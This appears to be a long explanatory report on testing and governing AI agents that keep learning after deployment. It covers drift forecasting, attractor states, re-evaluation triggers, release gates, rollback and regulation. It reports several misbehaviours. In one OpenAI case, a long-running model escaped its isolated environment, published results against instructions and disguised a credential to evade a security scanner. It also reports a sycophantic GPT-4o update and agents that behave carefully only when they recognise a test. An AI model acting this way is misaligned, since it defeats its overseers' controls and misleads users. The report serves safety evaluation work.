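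To test whether interaction causes drift, an evaluator could run the same agents on the same tasks for the same length of time, once together and once apart. At intervals during each run, the evaluator would give copies of the agents the same probe set to see whether the agents changed more when they worked together.

### What a group test should record

A group test should record each interaction between agents as well as the number of agents, because a few well-connected agents can account for much of the conversation. It should also log every shared memory, file and model update, including who wrote it, who read it and when. If an unsafe habit appears in ten assistants, the log can help show whether one of them passed it on or each developed it separately. Repeating the run with sharing switched off tests whether sharing was necessary for the habit to appear.

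The starting mix includes the models, their instructions, what is already in their memories and how many agents never change their behaviour. Each group in these controlled experiments ran on a single model. An invoice assistant will deal with suppliers' agents built on other models, so the evaluator should both vary the mix and use partners the developer has never seen.

The 24 agents in one run influence one another, so they count as one result for the group. If five runs are all safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe runs is 45%, and if forty runs are all safe, it falls to about 7%. The report should give the result of every run, because an average over the five Claude groups in the donor game would hide the two that never learned to cooperate.

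## Can an evaluator forecast how an agent's behaviour will develop?

Suppose a firm is about to give its invoice assistant to 500 offices. Tests can show what the assistant does today, but the firm also wants to know what the 500 copies will do after six months of learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every change when agents change often and differently for each user. They propose that evaluators instead study trajectories, the paths that an agent's capabilities and tendencies take while it is in use.

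### Simulated histories and predictive monitors

In the first part of the proposal, before release, evaluators run many copies of the agent through long simulated histories. At regular intervals they pause learning, test each copy's capabilities and tendencies, then resume learning. For the invoice assistant, they might put 300 copies through six simulated months and run a probe set on each once a month.

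Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which lets them vary one condition at a time or test an attack. They can also simulate users who react to the agent. For example, if an assistant stops asking for confirmation, the simulated users start preparing their invoices less carefully. The simulation also has to allow for agents that choose their own next input, for instance by deciding which tool to call.

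Monthly tests could miss the stability gap, the temporary drop in performance that can follow a change of task. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* therefore tested after every update in its main experiments. An evaluator who can't test that often could add tests when the agent's work changes, for example when the first Polish invoices arrive.

The second part is a predictive monitor, a program trained on the results. Each training example consists of a copy's state at one time, the inputs it then received, and its later test results. The monitor uses a deployed assistant's current state and upcoming inputs to predict its behaviour. For a forecast several months ahead, those inputs don't exist yet and will partly depend on what the assistant does, so the monitor has to allow for this. It should also indicate how uncertain each forecast is.

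A map shows which kinds of behaviour the agent can develop and how often ordinary use leads to each. If 6 of the 300 copies begin paying invoices with changed bank details unchecked, the firm can expect the same in about 10 of its 500 offices. A forecast concerns one instance, such as the assistant in the Kraków office, and can help the firm decide where to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider mapping more important for drift during ordinary use, but forecasting more important against attackers, because it could reveal that a particular sequence of inputs is steering an instance towards dangerous behaviour.

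### A forecast that works within one conversation

The working example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite covers learning within the context window. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave language models up to 128 example answers that fitted an unwanted persona, such as a psychopath. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. In some runs they also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona. Their formula for the log odds of an answer that fits the persona is

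b + am + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial inclination, m the strength of the push, a its effect, N the number of examples and γ their weight as evidence. The exponent makes each further example count for less. Suppose b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no push:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of an answer that fits the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
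| 81 | 3 | 95% |

By the formula, the persona becomes more likely than not at 36 examples, the crossover point given by (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). An evaluator who stopped after nine might conclude that the persona had little effect.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on held-out data, and predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. The held-out data contained new strengths of push but no new personas, so the researchers had to measure each persona before they could predict its behaviour. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Every example pointed the same way, whereas an invoice assistant's notes may support speed in one place and caution in another.

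### Forecasting the effect of training data

When an agent learns by changing its weights, a developer would like to know how a batch of data will affect its behaviour before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 failure modes, such as deception, became markedly more common. Frontier models asked to predict these increases from a sample of the data did little better than chance, and models predicting their own changes did worse than chance.

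The researchers' own forecaster did better. A language model first reads the dataset and rates how consistently and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the target model already is to it. In tests on stronger models and unfamiliar datasets, the forecaster scored a case where a failure emerged higher than one where it didn't about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801).

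A developer who relied on the forecaster would still get many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of cases where failures did and did not emerge, but failures emerged in only about 22% of the original test cases. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, about 39% of its warnings on those cases would be correct. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Removing flagged examples from a real dataset usually improved the results on these questions, but an audit of the models' behaviour in open-ended conversations found little advantage.

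A forecast can get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that one model would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time after training, and the actual rate was 63.4%. For two smaller models, the method needed between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of training, so a developer with enough computing power to use it could often train a copy and test that instead.

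Other recent forecasts concern agents that aren't learning. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model to predict, from one example of another model's reasoning, statistics such as how consistent its answers would be over repeated runs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from innocent-looking early steps that a task will end in an unethical action. Williams and colleagues forecast how a newly finished model will behave once released, before it has learned anything from its users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, their simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the simulation in safety reviews.

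The full proposal remains untested, because none of these studies ran an agent through months of simulated work and then compared the forecasts with what deployed instances did. Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring a trajectory, by repeatedly testing agents that learned from harmless tasks. A monitor trained only on the first few hundred steps could easily have predicted that the plateau in attack success would last, but in longer runs it did not.

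### When small differences grow

A predictive monitor works only if similar states and inputs lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow into large differences in behaviour, which is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Suppose the monitor's estimate of the assistant's state is off by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error doubles at every step of learning. The error reaches 0.032 after five steps and 1.024 after ten, which is more than the whole scale, so the forecast is useless. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

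In general, an initial difference δ₀ grows to about

δ₀e^(λt)

after t steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. With doubling, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Weather forecasts have this problem even though meteorologists understand the underlying equations well. Randomness in the agent doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can have positive Lyapunov exponents too.

There is some evidence that language models have such sensitivity. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model and followed the answers it produced. Nearly identical starting points led to different text, and the differences grew in sudden jumps. But the model's weights were fixed, and an agent can word its answers differently and still make the same payment.

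In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies towards different solutions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which is encouraging because a deployed agent starts from a trained model. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the doubling example overstates the problem here. Copies that end up with different weights may also be equally safe.

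An evaluator can directly measure how sensitive an agent is to small differences in its history. For instance, the evaluator could take two identical assistants, change a single invoice in the history of one, give both the same next 1,000 invoices, and compare them on a probe set. The evaluator also needs pairs with no changed invoice, to see how far they drift apart by chance. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this test to a Lyapunov exponent. The exponent averages the growth of infinitely small differences over infinite time, so it can miss an ordinary difference that grows rapidly over a few weeks.

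Sensitivity is worse for forecasts than for maps. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next July, but July's average temperature is fairly predictable. Similarly, the share of assistants that become careless might be stable even if nobody can tell which ones will. The chaotic players of rock–paper–scissors also had predictable average payoffs. Averages aren't guaranteed to be stable over any particular period, though, and forecasts of them fail if the simulated histories leave out part of what can happen.

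### Regions that no simulation reached

Mapping can fail because a system may have several attractors, regions where its behaviour tends to settle and stay. The one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. The simulated histories might all end in a safe region and miss a dangerous one.

Suppose one in 10,000 realistic histories would lead the assistant to pay any supplier that complains. The chance that none of 300 simulated histories would produce this fault is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%. If the assistant had a million users, about 100 of them would end up with an assistant that has the fault.

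One pair of nearly identical histories that diverge is enough to show that the agent can be sensitive, and one history that ends in a new region is enough to show that the region exists. Safe runs can't rule out either problem because they cover only some of the possible histories. If the 300 histories are a random sample of realistic ones and all end safely, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of realistic histories end badly. This bound does not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst history.

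Researchers have found behaviour resembling attractors in long conversations. In *Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, copies of one model talked to each other for 30 turns and settled into roughly the same habits across five opening prompts. One pair ended up repeating "Grades are local". In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found across three model families that a model that had behaved in some way earlier in a conversation, such as making things up, tended to keep doing so.

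In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Copies of the same model moved towards a characteristic style, and repeated runs ended similarly. The paper treats a separation score above 1 as evidence that a model's endings are distinct from those of other models, and all eight models scored above 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the formula can never give less than 1 and would give 2 for two groups with the same centre and spread. Four of the models scored below 2.

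Models also changed when they debated a different model. Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A simulation that includes only copies of one agent could therefore fail to predict how that agent would eventually behave with other partners.

An agent may also leave an attractor by chance, or users may make it harder to leave, for instance by praising an assistant for paying quickly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured chance escapes in small models stuck repeating the same text. Escape was more likely when the model chose its words more randomly. It became less likely as the loop continued, but the probability eventually stopped falling, so even a fairly predictable model could escape in a long enough run. A copy that looks settled after six simulated months might likewise change in the seventh. All this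 evidence comes from text within one context window, and whether agents with months of memory have attractors is unknown.

### Months of memory and agents that notice the test

A realistic simulation needs realistic memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that developers may be able to generate as much memory as a deployed agent would have, but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in it. For example, an assistant's late payment in March might lead a supplier to demand payment in advance in April. An employee then approves an exception in May, and the assistant extends that exception to another supplier in June. Writing a memory of any one of these events is easy, but keeping hundreds of such sequences consistent is much harder.

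The agent may also notice that its history is artificial. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues avoid most of the clues by starting from real conversations. Their approach works for predicting one reply, but the records can't show how users would have responded to that reply. If the agent has memory, a single clue could also have a lasting effect. An assistant that notes in its second month that every supplier replies within a second might behave as if under test for the other four months. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an agent choosing its own inputs may explore differently once it recognises an evaluation.

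Barez's worry that agents will learn from their tests applies even if they stop learning during the probes, because the results can still influence which agents stay in use. Suppose a firm resets every assistant that fails a monthly probe. The remaining assistants will include safe ones and any that have learned to be careful only when they recognise a probe. The firm can look for the second group by auditing a random sample of the remaining assistants' real payments.

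The number of runs required is a further obstacle. If each of the 300 copies handles 1,000 invoices a month, the histories require 1.8 million runs. Testing every copy on 3,000 probes each month adds another 5.4 million, and the evaluator may have to start again when the developer changes the model. Giving a million personal assistants the same monthly test would take 3 billion runs. A monitor that picked out the few assistants worth testing could avoid most of those runs, but only if it rarely missed a dangerous one.

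### Agents designed to be easier to predict

Developers could make an agent's behaviour easier to forecast by changing how it learns. One option is a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies of an agent that receive the same inputs. If every step halves the difference between two copies, a difference of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten steps. This removes both obstacles to forecasting, because small differences no longer grow and the copies cannot settle in different regions.

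The drawback is that a contractive agent forgets. The effect of any single instruction shrinks in the same way, so a payment rule that an employee explained in March would have almost no influence ten steps later unless someone repeated it. An assistant that remembers lasting instructions can't be contractive in everything it learns, although a developer might use a contractive learning rule for habits and store explicit instructions separately.

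Limits on learning are simpler. A developer could let the assistant learn suppliers' contact details but not change its payment checks, or stop it from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts have proved reliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers, which pause learning or restore an earlier state when a monitor detects that an agent has become unpredictable. The monitor must detect this in time, and restoring the assistant doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

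If an agent's memory is ordinary text, people and automatic filters can inspect what it has kept. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that agents with readable memory and tightly limited updates can be audited adequately without simulating months of use. But harmless-looking notes can still make an agent less safe, so reading the memory doesn't replace testing its effects. The post also predicts commercial pressure against limiting updates, because developers will have a reason to release agents with unlimited learning if these turn out to be much more capable.

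### Checking the mechanism behind a refusal

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez proposes monitoring the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests. If researchers knew that 50 internal features implemented refusal, for example, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of sampling a vast range of prompts. They might also detect a weakening mechanism before the model began to fail behavioural tests. Barez acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, since current methods mostly describe a model that stays the same.

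Later evidence suggests that a stable set of features to watch may be hard to find. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits, the connected parts of a network that support refusal, as Llama-3-8B went through safety training. It found that more than one circuit could account for refusals in the same model, and that the circuits' components gradually changed. A monitored circuit could therefore change while the model refuses as reliably as before, or stay intact while something else overrides it. An evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one would also miss slow change. For example, if every update replaced a random tenth of a circuit's components, only about 35% of the originals would remain after ten updates. The study covered safety training, so circuits might change differently when a model learns from its users.

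Checking the weights would also miss learning that happens through memory. The coding agent SE-Agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had notes, although its weights hadn't changed. Its refusal mechanism was still there, but the notes often kept it from working. To detect this, a monitor would have to examine the model's activations while the agent reads its actual notes.

Measurements of a model's internals might help evaluators forecast its behaviour even if nobody can fully explain refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores afterwards. A predictive monitor could use such measurements alongside the agent's notes and recent test results. Evaluators could use simulated histories to test whether adding the measurements makes the monitor's forecasts more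 accurate.

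## When must a changed agent be tested again?

Nobody can yet predict how an agent will develop well enough to skip new tests, and testing every copy after every change would cost too much. A firm therefore needs re-evaluation triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require a changed agent to be tested again. OpenAI has described three occasions when its tests missed a change in behaviour, and they help show which triggers a firm needs.

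### Three changes that OpenAI's tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on mathematics, coding and conversation, checked it for harms that a malicious user might cause, and tried it with a small number of users. The results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

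The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The user trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both training and a trial.

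OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its release tests and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

A change can also build up over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which became 175% more common after the launch of GPT-5.1. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers containing creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Mentioning goblins is harmless,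 but a careless habit could spread in the same way beyond the setting in which training rewards it.

The most serious of the three cases involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some OpenAI staff were using under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment meant to block outside access, then published results that its user had told it to post only internally. Another time, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that tests intended for shorter tasks had not detected such failures.

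OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks. The replay is good evidence about known failures, but it can't show how often the model will fail in new ways.

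### What each trigger can catch

A rule to retest only at new releases would have failed in two of these cases, even though none of them involved an agent that kept learning from its users. OpenAI knew the date of the April update and tested it, but the tests didn't measure the right thing, and OpenAI learned what to measure only from the incident. The long-running model needed new tests because it could keep working for longer.

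| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow change that nobody has noticed | Harm between two tests |
| Measured drift | Changed decisions on probes or in live traffic | Rare failures, and changes on requests outside the probe set |
| New tools or permissions | New routes to harm, before the agent uses them | New uses of tools the agent already had |
| Added training or memory | Effects of learning, if the firm logs every update | Changes in users, rules or other agents |
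| Incidents | Failures that no test included | Failures that nobody reports |

Which trigger exposes a fault sooner depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose the invoice assistant develops a fault that makes 0.1% of its payments wrong, and employees notice one wrong payment in five. In a firm with 20,000 invoices a month, the first report would come after about a week, when the assistant has made about five wrong payments. A large enough monthly test would expose the fault after two weeks on average. In an office with 1,000 invoices a month, the first report would take about five months, so the monthly test would expose the fault much sooner.

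A drift trigger should measure change since the last full test. If it compared each month's assistant only with the previous month's, a trigger set to go off when 3% of decisions change would never go off for an assistant that steadily changed 2% of its decisions a month.

A firm needs to group permissions, because a personal agent that asks for access to accounts as tasks require it could set off a full test every few days if every new permission required one. The firm might let the agent read another calendar without a test but require one before it can move money, run programs or write to people outside the firm. The firm also has to consider combinations of permissions, because an assistant that can read email from strangers and make payments is open to a fraud that neither permission would allow alone.

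### Release gates

A release gate is a set of conditions that an update must meet before anyone uses it. For the invoice assistant, these might include an upper limit on wrong payments, no measurable loss of safety compared with the reference checkpoint, and a review of every case that used to pass and now fails.

The same method works for updates to memory. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that repaired faulty programs with a fixed model and a short stored skill. After each batch of repairs, a language model proposed a new version of the skill, and the gate ran both versions on the same test programs. The gate accepted the new version only if there was good statistical evidence that this version did better on hidden tests for the current kind of task, and lost at most two percentage points on the other checks, which also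 covered every kind of task the agent had met before.

An update can pass such a gate and still make the agent worse at other kinds of task. One accepted skill helped with programs that go wrong at boundaries, such as the first or last item in a list. The agent's average score over the sequence was 0.713 when it used the skill for every kind of task and 0.816 when it used the skill only for boundary problems. An agent that never learned scored 0.775. The gate had no tests for kinds of task that the agent had not yet met. An update should therefore be approved only for stated kinds of task, and tested again before the agent uses it for others.

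Cheng, Du and colleagues also give a condition for a gate to do more good than harm. Let q be the share of proposed updates that help, G their average gain, and L the average loss from the others. If the gate accepts a share α of helpful updates and β of harmful ones, its expected effect is positive when

qαG > (1 − q)βL.

Suppose 90% of proposed updates help and are worth €100 each, while the other 10% cost €10,000 each. A gate that accepts 90% of the helpful updates and 10% of the harmful ones gains an average of €81 per proposal from the first group and loses €100 from the second, for a net loss of €19. An update process can therefore lose money even when most of its proposals help and the gate is fairly good.

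Adding a test lowers β only if it catches harmful updates that the other tests miss. Three tests that each miss 20% of harmful updates will together miss 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all miss the same ones. OpenAI's user trial probably had some of the same errors as the reward that caused the sycophancy.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group first and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. The group has to be large enough that the failure in question is likely to occur during the trial. If a new version makes one wrong payment in 10,000 and five offices each use it for 1,000 invoices over a month, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 39%. With 30 offices it is 95%, though someone still has to notice the mistake.

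A month's trial also reveals little about what an agent will learn in half a year. A firm could instead deploy assistants in 30 of its 500 offices three months before the rest. Those 30 would always have three months' more experience, so the firm could watch them for faults that the others might develop later. This would work better for faults that many assistants develop than for those that depend on one office's unusual history.

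Rollback means restoring an earlier version when a new one causes harm. For ordinary chat models, this mostly means switching versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For an agent that learns, the firm has to restore the agent's notes, skill files, permissions and workflow as well as its weights. Restoring June's snapshot in September would remove a harmful habit the assistant picked up in July, but also the lower payment limit that the finance department set in August. The firm would have to add the new limit again and test the restored assistant on September's invoices. Rollback also doesn't remove the assistant's notes from other agents that have copied them.

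### Why deleting a bad memory may not repair the agent

Restoring a whole snapshot discards a lot of useful learning, so a firm may prefer to delete only the memory that caused the trouble. But an agent also turns memories into workflow rules and skills. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of self-evolving agents that the same content can be harmless in a conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once it becomes a rule or skill.

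Suppose an employee tells the assistant in May that it needn't check a haulier's bank details because she has just phoned the company. The assistant saves this as a note. In June it summarises several notes into a rule that regular hauliers need no check, and in July it builds the rule into a skill file for transport invoices. Each step extends a permission for one invoice to more cases without the employee's approval. If an administrator finds and deletes the May note in August, the rule and the skill file remain.

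To repair this, the firm needs a record of what each memory came from. It can then suspend everything derived from the bad note and rebuild the rule from the remaining notes. If the assistant has trained on its own work, the record won't show which weights to change. OpenAI had this problem with the goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and many examples in its training data mentioned goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool not to mention them.

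Chen and colleagues stress that a repair is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, but a repair has to hold wherever the influence might come back. Blocking the next bad payment shows only that the assistant didn't make that payment. A fuller test would try the original request and then other requests that might bring up the rule or the skill. It would then let a copy of the assistant resume learning and test it again, because the copy might derive the same rule from old emails that nobody deleted.

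### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for medical devices that change after approval. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that the manufacturer described in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

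Such a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Its testing protocol sets pass marks in advance. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance expressly includes changes that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. A manufacturer that follows an approved plan can introduce the changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

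If the software learned gradually, the manufacturer would therefore have to test it again under the plan's protocol, but the FDA would have to review it again only if the learning went beyond the plan. This approach suits software that retrains on a hospital's scans to do one task better, because the manufacturer can specify the task and the pass mark. Such a plan would be hard to write for a personal agent whose users invent new tasks every day.

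Manufacturers can bring some devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the law also requires the manufacturer to compare its new device with the version the FDA originally cleared, as it was before any changes under the plan. A series of small changes therefore can't shift the standard for later products.

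### European rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. An agent that interviews candidates, like the one Zhang and Esposito studied, would count as high-risk, though an assistant that pays invoices probably wouldn't. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that wasn't planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

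Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn needs no new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. Learned changes beyond those limits do require a new assessment if they affect compliance, even though nobody decided on them. To set the limits for an agent with open-ended memory, a provider would need forecasts that nobody can yet make.

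The Act adds two duties that apply between assessments. Providers must design learning systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. They must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies. This monitoring could reveal that learning has changed a system too much, but the Act does not specify how much drift requires a new test.

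Most of this will take effect later than planned. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into other products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. The duty to repeat an assessment is in a later section of that chapter, but it has little effect until the requirements being assessed apply.

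General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable of them. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by elapsed time, training compute or the tools a model can use. They must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe its safety justification no longer holds, for instance after further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. If they plan to change a model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

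The code's rules are the most likely of those described here to catch gradual learning, because the six-month limit applies whether or not anyone notices a change. One of the exceptions weakens this limit by letting a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have stayed the same, but confirming this can take as much testing as a new assessment.

### California and New York

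California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers more discretion. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. These companies must also publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

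An agent that learns separately for each user may never have such a release. Whether its learning counts as a substantial modification depends largely on the company's own written criteria. The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a slow rise in wrong payments would not count as one.

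New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The reporting deadline starts after an incident, so it wouldn't require a test of an agent whose behaviour was changing without causing one.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

Since the American laws rely on companies' frameworks, the triggers in those frameworks matter.

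| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | Would gradual learning in use count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A published risk report every three to six months | At the next report, if it covers what deployed agents have learned |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't cover | Only if someone recognises the learning as an update or a significant change in conditions |
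| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Regular tests of its strongest models, with alert thresholds below the dangerous level | At the next regular test, if the test includes memory and tools |

OpenAI's framework also covers small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, but someone has to measure the gain before the rule can apply. A scheduled report or test doesn't depend on that measurement, though it may examine a fresh copy of the model. A fresh copy of SE-Agent, the coding agent whose refusals fell sharply once it had notes, would have passed because it had no notes yet.

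Google DeepMind relies on the margin between its alert threshold and the dangerous level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before its next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level. That is reasonable if abilities grow slowly enough, but the margin would need to allow for learning in use as well as new models. The company's framework also lets it update safeguards and their justification if monitoring after release shows a need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this but calls for more detail about what would make an update necessary.

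All three frameworks focus on severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. A firm that uses an agent for ordinary business therefore has to decide for itself when to retest the agent for fraud, leaks of private data and skipped checks.

### Safety cases with live evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can make re-evaluation more precise, because it records which claims depend on which assumptions. For the invoice assistant, the main claim might be that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong. The evidence would be the March test and a weekly random audit. The assumptions might be that the assistant has no new payment tools, holds fewer than 10,000 notes and receives invoices only in languages covered by the test. If one assumption fails, the firm knows which part of the argument to repair, and it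 could limit the assistant to small payments in the meantime.

Engineers have built parts of this for cars. SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, combines a safety case with a monitor that detects images unlike SMIRK's training data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published systems, cites it as an example of linking safety controls during operation to a structured argument. The review also describes systems in which monitoring prompts engineers to gather new evidence and evaluate safety again when conditions change. The robotics survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adopts the strict rule that nobody should presume evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change.

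*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that assurance after deployment was fragmented. Many safety cases did not specify how recent their evidence was. The review proposes that every safety case state when it must be checked again.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included long-term memory, tools and surrounding software. They also object that the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to increase because they make products more useful. The case should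 therefore specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on them, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in use. Running the same kind of tests more often would keep this evidence recent but would not make it much stronger. Their review also took six people one day a week for three months. At one update every five hours, Cursor's Composer would have more than 400 versions in that time. People can review the argument, its assumptions and the rules for revising it, but software has to check most updates to the agent against them.

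### Does the NIST proof apply to agents that learn?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so organisations should stop treating security as a task they can finish. The proof is about guardrails and does not establish that agents need repeated testing.

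Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers attacks through prompts on a system with a fixed policy that blocks some of them. A checker accepts a statement about a blocked prompt only if it can verify a proof. Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that some true statements of this kind have no proof the checker can verify:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement that every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits.
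2. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
4. The search program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For large n the program is therefore shorter than n bits, although it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

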